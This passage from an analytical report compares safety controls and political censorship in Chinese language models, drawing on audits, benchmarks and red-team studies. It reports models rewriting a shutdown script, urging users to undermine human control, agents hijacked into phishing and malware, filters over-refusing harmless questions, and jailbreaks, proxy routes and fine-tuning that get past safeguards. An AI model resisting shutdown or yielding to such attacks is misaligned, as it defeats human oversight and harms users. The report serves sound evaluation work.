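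Zhipu's reports are similar. *GLM-4.5* (2025) has a short safety evaluation based on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. GLM-4.5 scored 89.87, against 90.48 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 89.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The test's seven categories include illegal activities, privacy and bias, but none is political. A multiple-choice test shows only that a model can recognise the safe option, so a model could score 100 and still write malware on request. The training overview in *GLM-5* (2026) covers pre-training, long documents, reasoning, agent work and general reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention safety.

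A developer could disclose much more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models (no relation to Moonshot's Kimi K2), has a full safety section. Its team ran 88 English safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model, on its own models and on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team also tested the models as agents on 311 tasks, some of them malicious, involving browsers, code and files.

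Alibaba has been more open about its filter. Its Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of publicly downloadable models that classify prompts and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. A host can use Qwen3Guard as a service-layer filter that checks text as another model writes it. A developer can also use it as a reward model, in which case its judgements affect the trained model's weights. If Qwen3Guard is oversensitive about politics, a model trained with it could be too.

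The policy's list of unsafe content includes violence, hacking, sexual content, self-harm, copyright violation and "Politically Sensitive Topics". The written definition of the political category is narrow, covering only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about governments, history or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. The policy names no Chinese law.

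In practice, the political category seems to be broader. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard's stricter setting on everyday Taiwanese prompts, and Qwen3Guard flagged 21 harmless ones. Eighteen were about politics, and many of those were general discussion of public figures. The training method may explain this. Alibaba had earlier Qwen models vote on the labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, so the filter could have picked up any political caution in those models without anyone writing it into the policy.

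The developers' papers therefore show signs of the rules, but no developer describes training a model to refuse political questions, and the evidence for such training comes from outsiders.

### Blocks at the service

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) audited DeepSeek's R1 using 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives material censored in China. In February and March 2025, the researchers sent each topic to R1 through DeepSeek's API, almost always in Chinese, asking it to comment on "this social issue in China". For comparison, they sent 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage and the assassination of Shinzo Abe, and left the reference to China out of the request.

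R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics, or 1.9%. For four, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned an empty reply. The errors clearly came from the service, and the empty replies probably did too.

Other Chinese services do the same. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive prompts. This suggests that a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model.

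These filters can be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put questions about company reports to eight models from Chinese providers. Zhipu's and Moonshot's filters both rejected a question about the clothing company Ralph Lauren because its annual report mentioned disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Such refusals were rare, at 18 in 23,736 attempts. They also depended on the API, since the same model may refuse a question on its developer's API and answer it on someone else's.

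In the most recent audit, *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts for state propaganda campaigns. As a control, they asked for posts promoting 50 harmless political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They put each claim to the models in four ways, all in English, through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models.

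The table shows how often each of the four Chinese and two American models wrote a post that kept the claim intact. The study did not test any Qwen models.

| Model | Harmless claims | China-critical claims | Drop (points) | Claims from state campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 | 67% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% | 64 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 | 62% |
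| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | 99% | 92% | 7 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% | 18 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 97% | 97% | 0 | 78% |

Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, and the study counts these as refusals. Someone running Kimi K3 on their own machine wouldn't encounter these blocks. Excluding the blocked prompts, Kimi K3 complied with about 48 of 145, or 33%, and its drop in compliance shrinks from 64 points to about 55. The blocked prompts were probably the most sensitive, so the model might have declined most of them anyway. The filter therefore accounts for only a small part of the drop.

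### Suppression in the weights

A service-layer filter usually deletes an answer or blocks a question, so a reply that dodges the subject is more likely to come from the model itself. Qiu and colleagues found many such replies from R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The API returns both the reasoning and the answer. For 72 topics (11%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Questions about legal institutions, politics and historical events produced the most suppression of either kind, while questions about technology and the rural environment produced none.

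The 20 comparison topics produced no dodges either, but the sample is small. If R1 dodged 11% of all questions regardless of subject, a set of 20 would still show no dodges about one time in ten. The comparison topics also differ from the others in being both uncensored and foreign, so harmless Chinese topics would have been a better control. Counting keywords can also misclassify a paraphrase as evasion, although the dodges were concentrated in subjects that Chinese censors care about.

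Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct how R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, asked it to write the answer, and compared the result with R1's real answer. R1's real answers more often left out words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective". On broad social questions, they used more of the vocabulary of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. But V3 is also a DeepSeek model, so the method could miss suppression that both models share. It could also count ordinary differences in style as suppression.

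All of this evidence came through DeepSeek's API, so it can't prove where the control is. Better evidence comes from the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. DeepSeek's filter doesn't cover these models, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that R1's political censorship carried over to them. Qiu and colleagues note that the rates in that work were much higher than their own, though the models and methods differed.

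*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) summarises further work with similar findings. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions more often than foreign ones, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did reply. Another team built automated methods for finding censored topics and found that refusals in line with the party's positions persisted in "decensored" versions of the models.

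So people who download these models get at least some of the political controls. For V4 Flash and V4 Pro, it is uncertain how much. Quelle and colleagues say they can't distinguish safety training from filtering, and their results don't show how much of the drop would remain on a private machine. Much of V4 Flash's political control is probably in the weights, since it had a 78-point drop and no reported blocks like Moonshot's. Running the same 200 prompts on a downloaded copy would show how much of the drop remains.

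### Differences between languages, and the case of GLM

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It asked questions on which the Communist Party has a known position and measured the share of the party's talking points that the answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, about 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The score in Chinese was about the same as for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI used fewer questions in its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, so the two reports' scores aren't comparable.

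This pattern fits the filing rules, which cover services for the mainland public, most of whom write in Chinese. It doesn't show whether the control was in Kimi's weights, because CAISI doesn't say how it ran the model. A filter that works mainly on Chinese keywords could produce part of the pattern.

Another, more innocent explanation is that models learn from internet text, and Chinese internet text has already been censored. Quelle and colleagues cite Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that models rate a government more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. A model could therefore repeat official positions in Chinese even if its developer gave no thought to politics. This explains agreement with talking points better than it explains refusals, or answers that abandon what the model has just written in its reasoning.

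GLM 5.2 is hard to fit into any simple account of the rules. Zhipu files under the same system as DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet GLM 5.2 wrote 92% of the China-critical posts it was asked for in English. How the model was accessed can't explain this, because a filter can only reduce compliance, so the weights must allow at least that rate of compliance.

Zhipu may have trained its political controls mainly in Chinese, may rely more on its filter, which did reject the Ralph Lauren question, or may publish a different version from the one it filed. The standard requires test questions in every language a service supports, but regulators may not check English closely. In any case, the filing system evidently lets a developer publish the weights of a model that criticises China freely in English. Asking GLM 5.2 the same questions in Chinese would show whether the controls are missing or confined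 to Chinese.

### Why a model refuses

There is a strong case that the rules affect the models' political answers. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models avoid subjects that Chinese law requires them to avoid, and American models in the same test mostly don't. Foreign demand doesn't explain this, since no foreign customer wants a model that won't answer questions about Tiananmen. Commercial caution and patriotic staff might have produced some of this avoidance without a filing requirement, but Chinese companies are cautious about politics largely because the state punishes carelessness.

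Refusals to help with weapons or hacking are a less clear sign of the rules, because companies with no filing requirement train for them too. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on American benchmarks, including one that Anthropic built, and used an OpenAI model as the judge. DeepSeek seems to have been following industry practice.

Imitation is another possible cause. Guo and colleagues write that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that they didn't include these deliberately. ChatGPT's refusals are common online, and a model trained on enough of them could learn to decline a request for a bomb recipe without any safety training from its developer.

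The results suggest that the filing rules have little effect on these other refusals. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, under the same rules. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36% of the jailbreak prompts and R1 to 86%. Something other than the rules caused the difference, most likely R1's reasoning training.

The propaganda test also shows that stricter political control doesn't consistently come with stronger safeguards of other kinds. V4 Flash had the largest drop on criticism of China but still helped with 67% of the claims from state campaigns. Kimi K3 had a similar drop and helped with 25%, though its political filtering may have lowered that figure as well. GLM 5.2 did little to resist either. If one set of rules were driving both kinds of refusal, models that were strict about one should usually have been strict about the other. Four models from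 three companies are too few to settle the question, but their results show no sign of such a link.

A better comparison would sort questions by whether the rules mention the subject. Researchers would download Chinese and foreign models of similar ability, run them without any filter, and ask three sets of questions in both Chinese and English:

- subjects that the standard lists and foreign developers mostly ignore, such as separatism and the national image
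- subjects that both care about, such as terrorism and discrimination
- subjects that foreign developers train for and the standard doesn't list, such as nerve agents and malware

They would also need harmless questions on each subject, to catch models that refuse everything. If the rules drive safety training generally, Chinese models should refuse more often than foreign ones on the first two sets and less often on the third. If the rules affect only politics, Chinese and foreign models should differ only on the first set.

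After that second result, researchers would still need to distinguish industry practice from imitation. They could do so by testing the base model, the model after pre-training and before any safety training. If it already refuses to explain nerve agents, and does so in ChatGPT's stock phrases, it probably learned that from other models' answers. If the refusals appear only after post-training, the developer probably added them, though it may have copied them from another model.

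The developers could run an even better test, because they know which versions they filed. They could compare a filed model with an unfiled one built on the same base, such as a version for foreign customers, to see which refusals the filing process added. If regulators ever add weapons to the standard's list of risks, outsiders may be able to run a similar test by checking whether refusals of weapons questions rise in the next Chinese models and stay level in foreign ones.

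## Tests of help with weapons, hacking and other misuse

Misuse tests measure a model's refusals, its abilities or both. A refusal test measures how often the model declines harmful requests, made either plainly or with a jailbreak. A capability test measures how much the model could help if it complied. A model that refuses nothing but knows little chemistry may be less dangerous than one that refuses nine in ten harmful requests but can explain nerve agents when it complies.

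The tests described here used unaltered weights, so the results show the safeguards as the developers shipped them, before any retraining by an attacker.

### Plain requests and jailbreaks

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, a May revision called R1-0528, and V3.1. The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%.

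The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the closed American models may have had service-layer filters that the DeepSeek models lacked. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of three of the models, so unless CAISI had special access, it could have run only the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss this way.

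But gpt-oss has open weights too. If the 8% is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. So an open-weight model released in 2025 could probably resist this jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did.

CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and a browser. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In the same evaluation, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

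CAISI published these results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so results from testers with other interests are a useful check. FAR.AI, an American research group, found the same weakness in newer models. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% of jailbroken ones.

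DeepSeek paid for a more detailed test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published the report on 25 November. The two sides fixed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say in the design, the testing or the conclusions. Choosing the assessor still gave DeepSeek some influence, but the findings aren't flattering enough to suggest that this had much effect on them.

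Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 tests in the 84-page report, of which 16 are of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. The tests cover hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since April. But when its testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which they adjusted in response to the model's replies, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Since scores can't exceed 100, the model scored at most about 60 under attack in the area where it lost least, and at most about 35 where it lost most. That is better than the near-total failures in some other tests, though the scoring differs and the attackers may have been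 less skilled or less lucky.

### What the service-layer filter adds

Concordia AI also tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. Under attack, the guardrails raised its safety scores by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the subject, with the largest gain in biology. The lower scores, without guardrails, apply to anyone who downloads the weights. With the guardrails, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia tested, which is relevant to companies choosing an API.

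The filter had an even larger effect in DeepSeek's own tests of R1, but those used a fixed set of jailbreak templates, while Concordia's testers could adapt their attacks. A filter should do better against fixed attacks, though the two studies differ in too many other ways for an exact comparison.

When testers tried to shut the model down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised this as a test, so the figures may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. All of this testing went through an API, so the condition without guardrails only approximates a downloaded copy, though fairly well. DeepSeek has since adopted testing with every service-layer filter off as a step before it releases weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

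The evidence on filtering is weaker for Moonshot's models. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 through two routes for a group called Anzen Research. Reasoning and the filter were both on in Moonshot's own service, and both off on the American host Together, which ran the published weights. Any difference between the results could come from either change, including the large gap in how often the model tried to persuade users to undermine human control, which was 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together.

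The audit's refusal results are easier to interpret, because a blocked prompt usually produces an empty reply. Agarwal used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Kimi K3 on XSTest | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights on Together, no filter, reasoning off | 86.5% | 4% |
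| Moonshot's service, filter on, reasoning on | 98% | 70% |

Moonshot's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless prompts, so the filter probably accounts for most of the 66-point difference in the right-hand column. The filter also increased the share of unsafe requests stopped, but only by about 12 points. This suggests that it distinguished very poorly between harmless and unsafe requests. The figures are somewhat uncertain, since the audit's appendix lists different ones for the same test.

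Moonshot's filter also returned empty replies to 93% of harmless items from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. This could be a safeguard that Moonshot built for other reasons, since the filing standard doesn't list biological weapons, but it could equally be a side effect of a filter that blocks nearly everything. Overblocking also happens outside China. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was blocked on 757 of the same test's 1,273 biology questions.

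Results can differ even between two routes to the same company's servers. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Moonshot's API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all of them when the researchers sent identical requests to Moonshot through a third-party proxy. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the route, and users may be able to avoid a filter without downloading the model.

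### How much a compliant model could help

If jailbreaks defeat the refusals this often, the danger depends largely on what the model can do. The best evidence on hacking comes from two exercises that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran jointly on Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails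 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had planted for the attacker to find.

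Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they probably used a hosted copy. If Moonshot's filter was running, it didn't stop the attacks either.

The institutes switched off the closed models' service-layer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't show whether American models refuse more. The public versions of these models have those safeguards on. An attacker who subscribes to an American model has to get past a filter, and perhaps an account ban, before reaching the 28 steps, while one who downloads Kimi K3 gets its 17 steps without facing either.

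It is also unclear whether Moonshot wanted Kimi K3 to refuse. A security tester hired by a hospital needs the same exploit as a criminal attacking the hospital, so a model that declined all exploit work would be useless to the tester. Nothing blocked exploit development in the joint test, but the test doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who announced a criminal purpose.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be relatively weak at hacking because its training data contained few answers to advanced hacking requests. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block such requests, so those outputs would have included few answers to them. This explanation is speculative and depends on the accusation being true, and Kimi K3 may simply be a weaker model.

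DeepSeek's V4 Pro seems even less capable. Concordia AI found that it could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. CAISI (2026) similarly put the April version about eight months behind the American frontier overall, and estimated that it could solve 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

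The results in biology are less reassuring. V4 Pro beat human baselines on some of Concordia's tests, and Concordia thinks the model could make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. These skills are useful in both ordinary research and weapons work, but they fall well short of a demonstrated ability to guide someone through every stage of making a weapon.

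Kimi K3 also did well on biology questions. Agarwal reports that it answered 88.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for V4 Pro and 85.0% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model can guide a novice through an experiment, but the score is strong evidence that Moonshot had not removed biology from Kimi K3's training data, so the information would be available if the model's refusals failed.

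### Why some Chinese models score near the top

Other tests make Chinese models look very safe. In July 2026, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* found that Kimi K2.6 refused harmful requests on standard benchmarks about as reliably as Claude Opus 4.8. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the study from the security company Superagent. The study also tested Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

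The study then used an AI agent based on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to look at each model's weak spots, invent attacks, and try something else whenever an attack failed. An attack counted only if it worked again on a second run and survived a review for false positives. The last column below combines the attacks on ordinary refusals with those on jailbreak resistance, 24 for each model.

| Model | Standard tests: refusal score | Standard tests: jailbreak score | Adaptive attacks that worked |
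|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100 | 2 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100 | 11 of 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 | 18 of 24 |

Both sets of results can be correct. The standard benchmarks use fixed, public questions, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model with a perfect jailbreak score may resist only older jailbreaks and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who looks for weaknesses the developer didn't anticipate.

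Standard benchmarks also usually grade only the final answer. Superagent read the models' reasoning too, and sometimes found dangerous material there even when the final answer was a refusal. DeepSeek saw the same thing in its own tests of R1.

A high average refusal rate also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one success. If each rewording of a request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that refuses a request firmly may refuse every version of it. But an attacker who downloads the model can run a script that keeps trying all night, with no hosting provider to notice the repeated attempts.

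The adaptive results also deserve some scepticism, because each figure in the last column rests on only 24 attacks and the agent chose different ones for each model. The difference between Kimi and Nemotron is not meaningful, though the difference between either of them and Claude is probably real. The study offers the interpretation that Claude did better mainly because Anthropic surrounds it with other safeguards. That is somewhat at odds with the study's rule of giving no credit for prompts that a provider blocked, and Claude's refusal training may simply be better.

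Agarwal ran StrongREJECT, another fixed set of harmful prompts, on which lower scores are safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032, Kimi K3 0.048 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. StrongREJECT probably doesn't measure resistance to a determined attacker, because DeepSeek's model had the safest score of the three and every adaptive test of it suggests that it isn't the most resistant.

Chinese models also differ widely from one another. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) describes tests by the AI governance company Holistic AI in which each model received about 300 prompts. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 resisted every jailbreak, as did Claude 4.5. GPT-4.5 resisted 97%, DeepSeek's V3.2 87%, Kimi K2 42%, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models 84% and 32%.

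DeepSeek's 87% seems inconsistent with CAISI's finding that R1-0528 complied 94% of the time. The 87% is for a newer model, but the choice of jailbreaks probably matters more. Absolute figures in such tests depend as much on the attacks as on the models, so the spread within one test is more informative. Here, the gap between two Qwen models was wider than the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one. The filing rules apply to MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba alike, so they can't explain that spread.

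### Open models from other countries

Weak safeguards also occur outside China. Nemotron, which was developed without any involvement from Chinese regulators, did about as badly as Kimi K2.6 under adaptive attack. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, with Mistral last. The grades for xAI and Mistral suggest that neglect of safety has causes other than Chinese regulation. They don't prove that the companies' models are easy to jailbreak, because the index grades companies on matters such as governance, transparency and risk assessment.

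Open release explains part of the pattern, since people who download a model don't get the service-layer filter. But gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, seems to have held up fairly well in CAISI's test, and some open models do much better than others without a filter, so how much effort a developer puts into refusal training must matter as well.

A larger comparison of Chinese, American and European open models would help. Testers could run models of similar ability on the same machines, with no filters, and give the same attacker the same number of tries at each. Ubicloud's study comes close but includes only one open model from outside China.

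### Political refusals and misuse refusals in the same model

In their propaganda study, Quelle and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's political strictness and its other safeguards. The misuse results make it possible to check for a link with safeguards on hacking and weapons. For V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the middle column shows how much compliance in that study fell from harmless claims to China-critical ones.

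| Model | Political control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | The most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested by December 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55-point drop | Gave in to 18 of 24 adaptive attacks |
| Kimi K3 | 64-point drop, partly from Moonshot's filter | Refused 86.5% of plain unsafe requests without a filter, but attempted exploit development |
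| GLM 5.2 | 7-point drop | Took part in a simulated network attack and wrote jailbreaks for Ubicloud's study |

R1-0528 is the clearest case because one agency tested both its censorship and its resistance to jailbreaks. The model was heavily censored and had almost no defence against a common jailbreak. It was still the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in that evaluation, so a very small positive link between censorship and security is possible, but all three did very badly and the differences between them were slight.

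GLM 5.2 was permissive about politics, and nothing suggests that it was strict about hacking. It acted as the attacker in Ubicloud's study, but this is weak evidence that it was permissive about hacking, since the study was a legitimate safety test that a sensible model might help with. Kimi K3 falls in the middle on misuse. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without any Chinese filing requirement, has the best misuse results in Ubicloud's study. Across these models, strict political control doesn't predict strong protection against misuse. However, there are so few models, and almost every one had a different misuse test, that a modest link could exist without being detectable in these results.

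The table's political and misuse figures are also not fully comparable, because the political figures are for plain requests and several of the misuse figures are for jailbreaks. The Chinese models often refuse plain requests of both kinds. Developers don't seem to have made political refusals hard to bypass while neglecting the rest.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied political refusals in ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. The strictest models were not the hardest to get around. A model that refuses a political request may answer the same request when it is reworded. Refusals about weapons have much the same weakness, as one would expect if developers use the same kind of training for both.

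The political training is precisely targeted. Liu and colleagues kept requests the same and changed only the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the subject was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Political scientists have found a matching pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates a fair amount of complaint but suppresses attempts to get people together. General caution would not explain why refusals depend on the country. Because the refusals follow the Chinese state's particular fears so closely, there is little reason to expect them to extend to requests about nerve agents. The experiments can't establish whether regulation caused this pattern, because Chinese and foreign models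 also differ in training data and design.

A regulator might also have reason to be satisfied with refusals that a determined person can get around. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argued in 2018 that censorship can succeed through friction. Most people give up when information takes effort to find, so a government can shape what the public knows without stopping the few who persist. A chatbot that deflects questions about Tiananmen adds this friction even if a patient student can eventually get it to answer. Safeguards against biological weapons, by contrast, have to stop the rare user who wants to make one and is willing to spend time getting around them.

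## Experiments that change the weights

Most of the evidence on altered weights is about political controls, because companies openly remove these from Chinese models and advertise the results. People who remove safeguards against misuse have little reason to publish careful measurements. The political evidence is still relevant to misuse, because developers seem to use much the same training to make models refuse political requests and harmful ones.

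### Removing political controls

The first well-known example is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released on 18 February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released R1. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model describes it as R1 with further training to remove Communist Party censorship. eWeek reports that experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor. Perplexity then collected prompts that would draw censored replies and trained the model to answer them openly. According to the AI tool directory There's AI For That, the training set contained about 40,000 prompts. DeepSeek had used about 20 times as many worked examples to train R1.

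When researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that covered possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. Perplexity also tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and language models to check for evasive answers. It reports that the model's maths and reasoning didn't get worse.

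Some of the political training may have survived. Hugging Face user iliang asked the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, and complained in *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue* that the reply followed Beijing's line. This is only one exchange, and it looks more like a slant than a refusal, because the reasoning iliang posted mentions that Taiwan has its own government, army and elections.

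Before R1 1776, Willison (2024) described a weekend Leonard Lin spent testing Alibaba's Qwen 2 and noted that fine-tuning seemed able to remove the model's censorship.

More recent work reports very large effects. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an anoni.net News article, covers two companies that publish modified Qwen models, Interpretic AI and Hirundo. Interpretic took political questions from a study in *PNAS Nexus*, asked them in Chinese, and had another language model judge the answers. Hirundo wrote its own 500-question benchmark. The Qwen3.6 figures come from Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, a post on Hirundo's blog.

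| Model | Company that modified it | Censored or slanted answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 86.7% (98 of 113) | 3.5% (4 of 113) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Hirundo | 46.6% | 4.0% |

Both companies had a stake in these results, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November 2026. Interpretic doesn't name the model that judged the answers, and has published no paper or code. But a drop from 98 answers to 4 is too large for a somewhat unreliable judge to explain, and it fits what Perplexity found with R1.

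Interpretic calls its change a "targeted weight edit". Such an edit probably can't teach a model much modern Chinese history, so if the new answers are accurate, Qwen already had the facts. But Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. Checking the answers against a reference would show whether they are.

### A model trained on DeepSeek's answers

In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor on an experiment in which the San Francisco company CTGT distilled DeepSeek's V4 Flash into a separate "student" model. CTGT did not change the original weights, although people often cite the experiment as a case of stripping censorship from a Chinese model.

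CTGT then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four AI companies judged the replies. In general, V4 Flash's censorship didn't carry over to the student. For example, V4 Flash denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the student replied that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

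This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's censorship carried over to the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it. The results probably differ because the students were trained on different material. CTGT built its student for financial reasoning, so the training data may have contained little about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's students were probably trained on a wider range of answers, and some of them started as Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained to be careful.

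CTGT's experiment isn't evidence for Albergotti's conclusion that if censorship is this easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too, though the conclusion may well be true. The company didn't test refusals of dangerous requests, and its student model never had the censorship.

### Slant that survives retraining

Mills (2026) argues in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* that removing a Qwen model's refusals exposes a political bias. The article's main figure, that nearly nine in ten answers were censored or slanted, doesn't support this, because it seems to be Hirundo's 89.8% for Qwen3.6 as Alibaba shipped it. After Hirundo edited the model, the figure was 2.8%.

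There is better evidence that political controls survive when a company retrains a model for another purpose. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards after Japanese companies had retrained them.

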